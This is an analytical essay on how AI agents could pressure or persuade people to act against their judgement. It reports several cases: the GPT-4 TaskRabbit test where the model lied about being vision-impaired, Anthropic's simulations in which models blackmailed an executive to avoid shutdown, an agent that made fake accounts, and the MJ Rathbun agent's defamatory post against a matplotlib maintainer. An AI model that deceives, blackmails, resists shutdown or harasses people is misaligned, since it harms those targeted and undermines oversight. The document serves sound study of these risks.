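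A larger experiment, reported in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), did measure attitudes. In it, 480 people in Japan chatted with an AI that tried to improve their eating habits. In some conversations, a second AI took part as a fellow listener. It expressed doubts at first, and in some versions it accepted the advice halfway through. People's attitudes changed more when it accepted the advice than when it kept expressing doubts, and they changed most when it had also made small talk with them first. This is persuasion by example, since people reported a change in what they thought.

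These studies give little evidence that people will publicly go along with a group of machines while privately disagreeing. But an AI agent could pretend to be a group of people. In one real case, an agent created fake accounts to support its own request to a software maintainer. If the target believes the supporters are human, the result with the actors is a better guide to how the target will respond.

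### Is it easier to refuse a machine?

If people comply to avoid embarrassment, an AI should have less power over them than a person does. An AI can't look embarrassed or tell the user's coworkers, and the user can close the chat at any time. The spoken and written answers in the study of moral dilemmas support this, as do the experiments in which people followed unethical instructions less when an AI supervisor gave them than when a human did.

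The e-book experiment described earlier also points this way. Labelling the chatbot's sponsored books didn't make people choose them more often, whereas disclosing a human adviser's conflict of interest raised compliance by 28 percentage points in the first lottery experiment. People may feel no duty to help a chatbot's sponsor make a sale. But the difference may also arise because a printed label is less personal than a note from someone standing in front of them.

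However, being a machine can help an AI persuade people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model. Some believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they thought they couldn't change its view, and it persuaded them more. So an AI that can't make refusal embarrassing may still be good at changing minds, which is a different way to get people to act.

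The embarrassment of refusing can also return in at least three ways. The simplest is for the AI to pass as a person. If the clerk gets a friendly message from "Tom in procurement" and believes that Tom exists, turning him down is as awkward as turning down a real person. The awkwardness depends on what she believes about the sender, so a label saying that Tom is an AI would help only if she sees and believes it.

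The AI may also speak for a real person, as the finance director's assistant does in the earlier example. Even if the clerk doesn't mind disappointing the software, she may worry that the director will take her refusal as an accusation.

Finally, the AI may have a relationship with the user, as on companion apps, where chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 real goodbyes on six popular apps and found that the chatbot answered more than a third of them with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation longer, and sometimes led to many times as much further engagement as an ordinary goodbye. The paper attributes this to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

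This shows that an AI can get people to put off something they had just decided to do, apparently without making them enjoy staying. It is weaker evidence about guilt, because people could have stayed out of curiosity about what the chatbot was hinting at, or to tell it off. Most people also don't think it is wrong to chat for a few more minutes. The same replies made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so the tactic can damage the user's relationship with the chatbot, which it depends on.

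Besides staying to chat, an attached user might send money or keep a secret from a partner if an AI companion asked, but the farewell experiments didn't test requests like these. Some users would probably think they should agree, because helping a friend seems right to them, even if it's a chatbot. Others might think they shouldn't but agree anyway to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings, whether or not they believed it had any.

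How an AI makes a request also affects how much pressure it can apply. A written message gives the clerk time to think, check with someone, or not answer, while most people in the library-book, phone and lottery experiments had to respond to someone standing in front of them. An AI can give the clerk less time by phoning her and waiting for an answer, or by writing that the supplier will cancel in ten minutes, even if that deadline is invented.

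## Payment and threats

Money and threats can make refusing much worse for the clerk than awkwardness alone does, and they work even if she doesn't care what the sender thinks of her. Suppose her manager offers her £2,000 to make the payment, or hints that she will lose her job if she doesn't. Neither message gives her any reason to think the supplier is genuine, so she still thinks the payment is wrong. But both increase what she expects to lose by refusing (r in the earlier model). The bonus counts towards r because she gives it up if she refuses.

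A large payment may protect a person's judgement, because it gives her an obvious reason for what she did, as $20 did for students in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. It can also make her more suspicious, since nobody normally pays £2,000 extra for a routine bank transfer.

### Offers, threats and manipulation

An offer leaves a person better off if she agrees and no worse off if she refuses, while a threat leaves her worse off if she refuses. Better and worse are measured against what would have happened if nobody had proposed anything. Suppose a manager says, "Make the payment and I'll renew your contract." This is a threat to take something away if he would have renewed the contract anyway, and an offer if the contract would otherwise have ended.

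The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1969 that a proposal can be compared with two baselines, what a person expects and what others owe her. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day says he will skip the beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Similarly, if the clerk is entitled to a decision based on her work, making her contract depend on an improper payment threatens her even if she had expected to lose the job.

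Coercion also differs from manipulation. A credible threat gives her a real reason to comply, and she can weigh it clearly. Manipulation interferes with the weighing, for example by making her feel guilty about a supplier who doesn't exist. A bluff is both coercion and manipulation, because the threat depends on a false belief. She can defeat a bluff by finding out that the manager has no say over contracts, but checking the facts won't help her if he does.

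### AI systems that hire people

The best-known case of an AI hiring someone comes from a test of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, made public in 2023. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, which ran the test, shows that the model had substantial help, though people often retell the story as if it came up with the plan itself. The prompt included instructions to hire a human to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out software, along with an account on the odd-job site TaskRabbit, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher carried out the model's browsing commands by hand and, when the model got stuck, replaced its next step with a hint to ask the worker again.

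The model offered $20, and the worker opened the account within minutes. He then solved a puzzle from a screenshot and asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it should make up an excuse, and told him it had a vision impairment. He solved the next puzzle too, but it had already timed out, and the researcher ended the test.

Nothing in the conversation suggests that the worker thought the job was wrong. His one recorded doubt was about who had hired him, and the model lied in response. He took the job for the money, but a false belief may have kept him doing it, so this isn't a clear case of someone acting against his judgement.

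AI agents can now hire people without researchers setting up an account for them. RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets software post tasks and pay people to do them. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles and holds payments in escrow until the task is done. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an agent there usually works for a company or a developer, and that the tasks are small, such as checking whether a shop's address exists.

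It is hard to tell how many of these tasks an AI chose. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks and found that 99 had been posted through channels meant for software. A person can use those channels too, but one account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, so software probably posted them, even if a person chose the tasks. The site recorded the requester as "human" on all 99, so workers had no reliable way to know whether an AI was hiring them.

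By the end of May the labels had changed, but they were no easier to check. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 779 listings, of which 676 were labelled "human" and 72 "agent" or "bot". Those 72 came from only 20 requester names. The two rival sites it searched were almost empty.

*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that, according to RentAHuman's founder, people who run or use agents post most of the site's listings. One worker earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". A Hungarian artist had placed the order to try out the site. Another earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it, although the listing gave no reason. These cases show that people will do odd things for small sums without an explanation, but both tasks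 were harmless.

Mehta and Deshkumar found some listings that asked workers to open online accounts in bulk, pose as someone else in job interviews, or help get around login checks. The impersonation listing, which a person appears to have posted through the ordinary website, required discretion at all times. That should have warned applicants that something was wrong, yet a related listing from the same poster drew 72 applications, and the request about login checks drew 79. These figures don't show how many people would have done the work, and workers had filled fewer than 3% of the places on offer across all the listings. Nobody asked the applicants what they thought of the work.

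Such jobs existed before AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier studies in which about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating fake accounts. So an agent that hired people for dishonest work would be joining an existing market.

### Paying for sabotage

Human recruiters have also got people to do serious harm by paying them. European prosecutors have linked a series of arson attacks since 2022 to Russian intelligence services, which often find people through messaging apps and pay them for a single job. Lithuanian prosecutors said a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024 for a promised €10,000 and a used BMW. In Britain, Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer, took instructions over Telegram from contacts linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. He arranged for other men to burn down a London warehouse that held goods bound for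 Ukraine.

The Ukrainian probably didn't want to help the country that was invading his own. The orders came through intermediaries, so he may not have known who was behind the job, but he knew he was setting fire to a shop. The recruiters therefore didn't need to win him over to a cause.

That does not show that he acted against his judgement. A person who takes money for arson may think it is wrong and do it anyway, or may not mind. Court cases rarely establish which, and the harm to the victims is the same either way.

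Payment on an open market can produce a harmful act even if it would change almost nobody's behaviour. Someone who wants a particular clerk to make a payment has to overcome her objections, but someone who posts a job publicly only has to reach one person who has few objections or desperately needs money. Finding such a person is easier than pressuring the clerk. The typical RentAHuman listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample had 695 views, so about one viewer in 700 would have to accept to fill a single place.

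### Blackmail in simulations

The main evidence on AI threats comes from simulations published in June 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the best-known one, a model controlled a fictional company's email system. It read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario with 16 models from several companies and counted how often each one tried to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

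These rates don't estimate how often AI systems would blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers gave the model the secret, the deadline and a way to send messages, and deliberately closed off most of the harmless ways to avoid being shut down. The models may also have noticed that the situation was artificial. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

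The executive in the simulations was fictional, so even a 96% rate of making threats doesn't show how often the threats would work. A real executive might cancel the shutdown, but he might also confess to his wife, call the police or have the system switched off at once.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero in this test. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios only reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%.

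heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* describes the problem as "now considered solved", which goes further than Anthropic does. A model can learn to pass a known test and still behave badly elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on made-up scenarios like these, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also says that its checks can't yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. And pressure on real people has already occurred outside this test, as when an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

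### Control over someone's livelihood

An employer can threaten someone without knowing a secret about them, because it controls their pay. Some AI systems now do part of an employer's job. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna chose the stock and hired the staff. The founders told Good Morning America that they only watched the hiring, in which Luna sometimes offered people a job after about three minutes on the phone. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent at a café that Andon Labs runs also advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants and made offers by itself.

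*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes the part people played in the firing that made Luna known, in August 2026, as the first AI to fire a human. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs asked it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended letting the worker go, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

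Luna had much less power over its staff than a human manager usually has, because Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay. Andon Labs also says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. One employee described his boss to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity". The shop shows that an AI can find people and give them work, but not whether they would follow an instruction they objected to, since they had little to lose by ignoring it.

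Ride-hailing drivers have had more to lose. In 2015 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers, whose apps gave them 15 seconds to accept each trip. Drivers who turned down too many risked losing access to the app, so they accepted trips they would rather have refused, and didn't need to be convinced that the trips were worthwhile. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark found in 2016 that Uber drivers often had to accept a trip before they knew the destination or the fare, and took unprofitable ones because they feared the same penalty.

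Drivers also found ways around the rules. Lee and colleagues interviewed some who switched off the app in areas where they didn't want to pick people up, which let them avoid trips without formally refusing them. YeckehZaare cites studies in which workers under closer monitoring trusted the platform less, and others in which workers avoided tasks that involved tracking. This kind of pressure should work best on people who can't leave because they have no other source of income.

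These studies show that software can give an instruction, detect a refusal and apply a penalty without a human supervisor intervening. They don't establish the broader claim about harmful acts, because the drivers mostly thought a trip was bad for them, not that it was wrong to drive the passenger. The apps were also enforcing rules that a company had chosen, but if a company let an AI agent set its own instructions through the same system, the agent would have the same power over the workers.

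RentAHuman has a weaker version of this arrangement, since a worker who abandons one task loses only the fee. An AI employer can still be persistent. In *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, Wilkins quotes a reporter who took work through the site and complained of "incessant messages from an AI employer". Requesters may also keep information about a worker after the job ends. In YeckehZaare's sample of 779 listings, requesters asked for something that identified the worker in 241 and for proof of the worker's location in 83. An honest requester might want this information to prevent fraud, but a dishonest one could later use it to threaten a worker who had done something they wanted to keep secret. YeckehZaare did not look for such threats, and his data couldn't have shown them.

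### What an AI would need

An AI needs access to money to pay someone. The researchers supplied the money in the GPT-4 test, and Andon Labs supplied it for Luna. An agent with a company card could pay people on its own if its purchases didn't need approval, though each payment would leave a record.

A promise of money is sometimes enough to get someone to act. One of the two researchers behind the RentAHuman security study applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, completed it and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. A requester can therefore get a small action without paying, but probably not repeatedly from the same person, and few people would commit a serious crime without some money in advance.

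A threat has to be credible in two ways. The target must believe that refusing will bring the harm, and also that complying will prevent it. Suppose exposure would cost the executive L, and he puts the chance of it at p if he refuses and q if he complies. The threat then adds this much to r:

(p − q) × L

If L is 20, p is 0.6 and q is 0.2 (invented numbers, like the others in the model), the threat adds 8. If he realises the AI could keep a copy of the emails and make another demand next month, q might rise to 0.5, and the threat would add only 2. If he can cut off the system's access to email before it sends anything, p might fall to 0.2 while q stays at 0.2, and the threat would add nothing. An AI that depends on its target's company for its access is therefore in a weak position to threaten him, unless it can act faster than he can or has already sent the material elsewhere.

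Keeping a threat or an improper offer secret is even harder, because the recipient can show it to someone else, and a written threat is evidence. The clerk could forward her manager's message to the finance director, and if an AI had written it, the company could examine the system's records and turn the system off. An AI that makes the same offer to hundreds of strangers needs only one to accept, but any of them could report it.

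Public job listings are even easier to inspect. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after classifying those same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, and a careful requester could reword a task to avoid them. A blackmailer's target, by contrast, may have a strong reason not to report the threat, because reporting it could reveal the secret.

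## Divided tasks, shared responsibility and routine approval

A bribe or a threat gives the clerk a reason to go against her judgement. But if she never forms a judgement about the payment, she has none to go against, and a polite request or a few pounds may be enough.

### Helpers who don't know what they are part of

On 13 February 2017, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. He died within hours. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were playing a harmless prank for a TV show. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Last defendant charged in airport killing of Kim Jong Un's brother* (2019), four North Koreans whom prosecutors named as co-conspirators left Malaysia the same day.

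If the women were telling the truth, they thought they were carrying out a prank, and they were right that the prank they had in mind was harmless. Nobody would have needed to convince them that killing was acceptable or frighten them into it.

No court established that the women were telling the truth. Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018) reports that the prank defence did not persuade the judge, who found enough evidence of a "well-planned conspiracy" to make them present their case. In March 2019, after lobbying by the Indonesian government, prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah. DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* notes that this was not an acquittal and that the prosecutor gave no reason. Huong later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing injury and went home that May.

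The evidence against Huong included surveillance footage of her washing her hands afterwards. But someone would wash off an unfamiliar liquid even without knowing it was poisonous. Murder in Malaysian law requires an intention to kill, so the case depended on what the women knew, which their actions alone couldn't establish.

A more ordinary example is the money mule, who moves stolen money through their own bank account. *Money Mules*, published by IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, describes mules who believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner. Others ignore warning signs, sometimes after bank staff have spoken to them, and most of these mules were unaware of the scheme at first. A third group understands the scheme and takes part willingly. A mule who starts out unaware can therefore come to avoid judging what she is doing. After the bank's warning she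 has enough information to work it out, but she may prefer not to, especially if she would have to admit that her romantic partner isn't real.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents could soon organise crimes by hiring people for separate parts and telling each person only what they need to know. This is a legal argument about possible cases, not evidence that such crimes have happened.

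Krook quotes a RentAHuman listing for someone to meet a man called David outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 and hand him a cold Pepsi. It was probably a joke or a demonstration, but whoever took the job would have had only the listing to judge by. Most paid errands come with similarly little explanation, and a courier seldom knows what is in the parcel. A worker who refused every task without a stated purpose would mostly refuse honest work, so it is unreasonable to expect workers to catch the rare harmful task on their own.

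When someone unknowingly helps with a crime, the law usually holds whoever planned it responsible instead. Krook expects the liability of people hired by an AI to depend similarly on what they knew. This leaves a problem when a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it, with the help of a worker who doesn't know. The user didn't intend the crime, and the law doesn't treat software as having a guilty mind. Krook borrows the term "responsibility gap" for this, and proposes making users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent.

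Strict liability would give workers a reason to ask what a task is for. But it would also put some of the burden on the people who know least, and a dishonest requester could lie to them. Someone who can see several of the tasks together is much better placed to spot a problem. In the clerk's company, one colleague might add the supplier, the clerk might type in the account number, and a third person might release the day's payments, and none of them might notice anything odd. An accountant with the whole file would see at once that there was no purchase order.

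### Leaving the dishonest part to a machine

People can also know roughly what is going to happen and leave the details to someone else. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants in the US saw ten rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

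In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways. A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The two studies had very similar results, and the table gives approximate figures for both.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest |
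|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Machine following rules | Stated what to report for each number | 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of sample reports | 50% |
| Machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule to report a six after rolling a one has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that the machine worked out the rest.

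The 15% somewhat exaggerates the effect of the dial. It had seven settings, and the researchers counted participants as honest only if they chose the setting at the accuracy end, so moving the dial one notch towards profit counted as partial cheating. But this can't explain the whole difference, because full cheating also became more common, and the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of these categories. They hadn't expected the drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, and vagueness can't explain it because the rules were explicit. Perhaps people find it easier to set a dishonest policy once than to lie ten separate times.

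It is also unclear whether these participants thought they were doing wrong. The researchers asked about moral emotions afterwards and found no clear pattern. Some may have seen the dial as a game setting and had no objection to overcome. Others may have known what "maximize profit" would mean and found choosing it easier to live with.

In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, for a human and for an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no reliable difference between those for the human and those for the AI. In a repeat of the study with a task about declaring earnings for tax, people asked machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average and asked humans to declare 85.0%, a small but reliable difference.

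The bigger difference was in how the instructions were carried out. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models followed about 60% to 95%. Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The human refusals still matter because when dishonest instructions pass through several people in an organisation, some of them will refuse. Replacing those people with software could remove this unplanned check.

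In all of these experiments the human proposed the cheating. To get a person to act wrongly by this route, an AI would have to offer the vague option itself. An assistant that asks the clerk whether it should "clear the overdue payments" may get a yes more easily than one that asks whether to pay a supplier without a purchase order. This is an inference from the dial results that Köbis and colleagues didn't test, but they do recommend avoiding designs that let users easily claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction.

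### Advice as an excuse

An adviser can take some of the blame for a decision without making it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes an earlier study, also led by Leib, in which people lied more for money after reading AI advice that encouraged dishonesty. They followed AI and human advice about equally, and felt that they shared responsibility with the adviser to the same degree in both cases. But the amount of lying doesn't show whether the advice convinced people that lying was fine or gave them an excuse for something they still thought was wrong.

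The 2025 experiment tested whether other people accept the excuse. First, 60 people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some got advice from a person or from GPT-4, and others got none. Then 633 Americans saw descriptions of these choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each chooser. Each point spent took three from the chooser.

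Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing someone who had chosen selfishly without advice. They spent 4.34, about a fifth less, if an adviser had recommended the selfish choice, and 6.12 if the chooser had ignored advice to be generous. It made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human (after selfish advice, the averages were 4.33 and 4.35). Evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI ones, but they held the chooser mainly responsible in both cases.

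Following an AI's advice excuses people about as much as following a colleague's, and neither excuses them much. Some of the leniency may not be about blame, because evaluators also punished generous choosers slightly more when those choosers had ignored selfish advice. The evaluators seem to have mildly disliked people who ignore advice. The experiment measured how evaluators reacted, not what choosers expected, so it doesn't show that anyone behaved worse because they had an excuse.

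### When several people are responsible for checking

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less responsible when others are responsible too. It may help explain why almost all of Milgram's participants continued to the end when someone else pressed the switches.

Among people whose job is to check things, it can cancel out the benefit of having more of them. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of bad payments. Three reviewers who are each that careful, and who make their mistakes independently, would together catch 99.2%. But if each relaxes because the other two are also checking, and catches only 40%, the three together catch 78.4%, slightly fewer than the one careful reviewer. (These figures are invented.)

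In a recent experiment, which Krass describes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Emma Wiles and her team tested whether this happens when one of the colleagues is an AI. They gave HR and finance managers up to five documents containing errors and 20 minutes to review them. They told some managers that an unnamed AI tool had written the documents, some that a colleague called Alex had, and some that an AI team member called Alex-3 had.

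Overall, the label made no statistically reliable difference. But among managers whose organisations already treated AI systems as employees, those who thought Alex-3 had written the documents monitored them 16% less intensively than those who thought an AI tool had. They also relied more on further reviews by other people, and assigned more of the accountability to the AI. One manager said that when an agent named Kevin makes a mistake at their company, people ask why Kevin made it.

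*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger-sounding results from what appears to be the same study. According to a summary of the article, managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, while individual accountability fell by 9 percentage points and the AI's rose by 8. The summary doesn't mention that the overall differences were unreliable.

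The subgroup result deserves some caution. Between 23% and 31% of the managers surveyed said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart or described AI as a teammate. If those shares also held among the 813 usable responses, each label had only about 60 to 85 managers in the subgroup. Researchers who find no overall difference and then look at subgroups will sometimes find one by chance. Still, the direction makes sense, because people can't blame a tool for a mistake in the way they can blame a colleague.

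Cost also affected how often managers passed the checking on. In the control group, 98% asked a superior for another review when it was free, compared with 45% when it was costly. Asking for a free second opinion is sensible, but if everybody does it automatically, the superior may assume that the manager has already read the document properly.

### Following the system instead of checking

Automation bias means following a system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation even when the evidence against it is in front of them, or to miss a problem because the system didn't warn them. The clerk might pay the unknown supplier because her software has marked it "verified", or not check an invoice because the software hasn't flagged it.

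It can be reasonable to follow a system against one's own first impression. Suppose the software is right about 95% of suppliers and the clerk is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 23 of every 100 suppliers. The software will be right on 19 of those and the clerk on the other 4. If she can't investigate further, she does better by deferring every time, even though she gives up a correct judgement on those 4. An experiment that tested only those 4 would make deferring look like a mistake.

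The calculation depends on the 95% applying to this case. It wouldn't apply if the software had been tested on familiar suppliers and this one was new, or if someone had set out to deceive the software. It also doesn't apply to an AI agent that is trying to get the payment made, because the agent is then an interested party as well as an adviser. The calculation also assumes that she can't check for herself, but she could phone the supplier.

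Suppose an experimenter records the clerk's first answer, then shows her the AI's answer, and she now approves the payment. Her case could fit any of the first three rows of this table. If the experimenter hadn't asked for a first answer, it could also fit the last row.

| What happened | View before seeing the AI's answer | Private view while approving |
|---|---|---|
| She changed her mind | It's wrong | It's fine |
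| She deferred | It's wrong | It looks wrong to me, but the system probably knows better |
| She acted against her judgement | It's wrong | It's wrong, and I shouldn't approve it |
| She didn't check | None | None |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. A clerk who defers still can't see why the payment is all right, but she thinks approving it is the right decision, so she isn't acting against her judgement. Evidence about the system's mistakes could change her decision, but it wouldn't change that of the clerk in the third row, who already thinks the system is wrong and is approving the payment for another reason, such as not wanting to explain a delay.

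Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, offer one way to tell a change of mind from deference. Their account is conceptual and has no data. In it, a person takes on a belief from an AI in stages. The AI's answer helps produce the belief, the person acts on it, and the belief keeps guiding what they think and do. They contrast this with relying on the AI once or deferring to it in a particular situation. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy food, goes to the expensive supermarket it names, and becomes a regular customer who seems to belong to a "posh" crowd.

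The part about persistence suggests testing the clerk on a similar supplier a month later, with the software switched off. If she approves it and can say why, she has probably changed her mind. If she goes back to refusing, she was probably deferring or giving in. The part about action is less useful here. Guingrich and colleagues treat acting on a claim as a sign that a person has begun to believe it, but people also act on claims they reject, as the clerk did when she paid.

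### What a high approval rate shows

Many AI agents that write software ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. A user may have to decide on dozens of these requests a day. Even a 98% approval rate would not show that users had stopped reading the requests, because most of them may be harmless, and a careful user would approve those too.

In a hypothetical example, two users each receive the same 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful, and each user rejects 19. The first reads every request and rejects 9 harmful ones and 10 harmless ones that looked suspicious. The second chooses which to reject at random, without reading any.

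| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved, out of 10 | 1 | 9.8 on average |
| Harmless requests approved, out of 990 | 980 | 971.2 on average |
| Overall approval rate | 98.1% | 98.1% |

Both users have the same approval rate, although the inattentive one lets through almost ten times as many harmful requests. To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful. A company could add harmless test requests that look dangerous and count how many each user catches. The time a user takes is a weaker clue, because an experienced programmer may need only two seconds to recognise a safe command.

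An approval rate is much more informative when the share of faulty requests is known. In the experiment with the switched letter, every switched letter was wrong, so careful readers who still wanted to cancel should have sent none of them, yet three-quarters of people sent theirs. The rate alone still doesn't show how many missed the switch and how many no longer wanted to cancel.

A user can start out reading every request carefully and stop for understandable reasons. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and each check takes 20 seconds, she will spend an average of about five and a half hours reading for each harmful request. She has a 90% chance of seeing none in her first 100, so reading them will seem like a waste of time. By the time a harmful one appears, she may click "approve" as automatically as people accept the terms of a new app, even though her opinion of harmful commands hasn't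 changed.

The habit becomes more dangerous if more of the requests are harmful. Suppose the agent malfunctions, or an outsider tampers with it, and 50 in every 1,000 requests become harmful. The careful user still catches nine in ten of these, so her approval rate falls to about 94.5%. The inattentive user still approves 98.1% of all requests, including about 49 of the 50 harmful ones. An approval rate that stays the same while an agent's behaviour gets worse is therefore better evidence of carelessness than a high rate alone.

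## Two AI agents that put pressure on software maintainers

In 2026, two AI agents put pressure on software maintainers who did read the requests they received. Maintainers look after open-source software. Anyone can use such software for free and propose changes to its code, but a maintainer decides whether to accept them. Neither agent got its code accepted.

Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers, and other programs may rely on code that only one or two maintainers check. If a maintainer accepts malicious code, it can reach the computers of people who have never heard of the project. Security researchers call an attempt to spread malicious code this way a supply-chain attack.

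Unlike the clerk, a volunteer can't lose her salary by refusing. But she can lose time, goodwill and reputation, because the arguments usually take place in public and a stranger with a grievance can prolong them as long as he likes.

### A rejected contribution to matplotlib

Matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that AI tools had caused a surge of poor contributions, so the project required a person who understood the code to take responsibility for each new contribution. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make matplotlib faster, and Shambaugh rejected the change. He had also reserved that task for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken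 him to do it.

Willison (2026) quotes the agent's public reply, which included "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" and a link to a post of about 1,100 words on the agent's own blog. In the post, the agent said Shambaugh had acted out of insecurity and fear of competition. It used his past contributions to portray him as a hypocrite, drew on personal information from elsewhere on the internet, and stated invented details as fact.

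The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects. Matplotlib's maintainers never accepted the change. After more discussion, they decided the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would have rejected the change from anyone.

Shambaugh thinks the attack could have worked on somebody else, and he gives reasons why he was a hard target. He knew the author was software, so he wasn't afraid that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had removed his personal details from the companies that sell them, and he had time to write a reply the same day. These things reduced what he stood to lose by refusing (r in the earlier model).

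The post did better with bystanders. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online supported the agent, usually where people had followed a link to its post rather than to his account or the original discussion. This is his impression, and some of the commenters may not have been human. But it suggests that persuasion and pressure can work together, because people who believe a false story about a maintainer can make it more unpleasant for him to refuse.

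The post was a poorly designed threat, because giving in wouldn't have prevented the harm. The agent had already published it, and Shambaugh mentions no offer to remove it if he relented. The post might put more pressure on the next maintainer, who can see what happened when Shambaugh refused.

### What the agent's operator did

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator called the project a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and mostly left it alone. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the complaints began, they told the agent to act more professionally but kept it running.

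The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about backing down had appeared.

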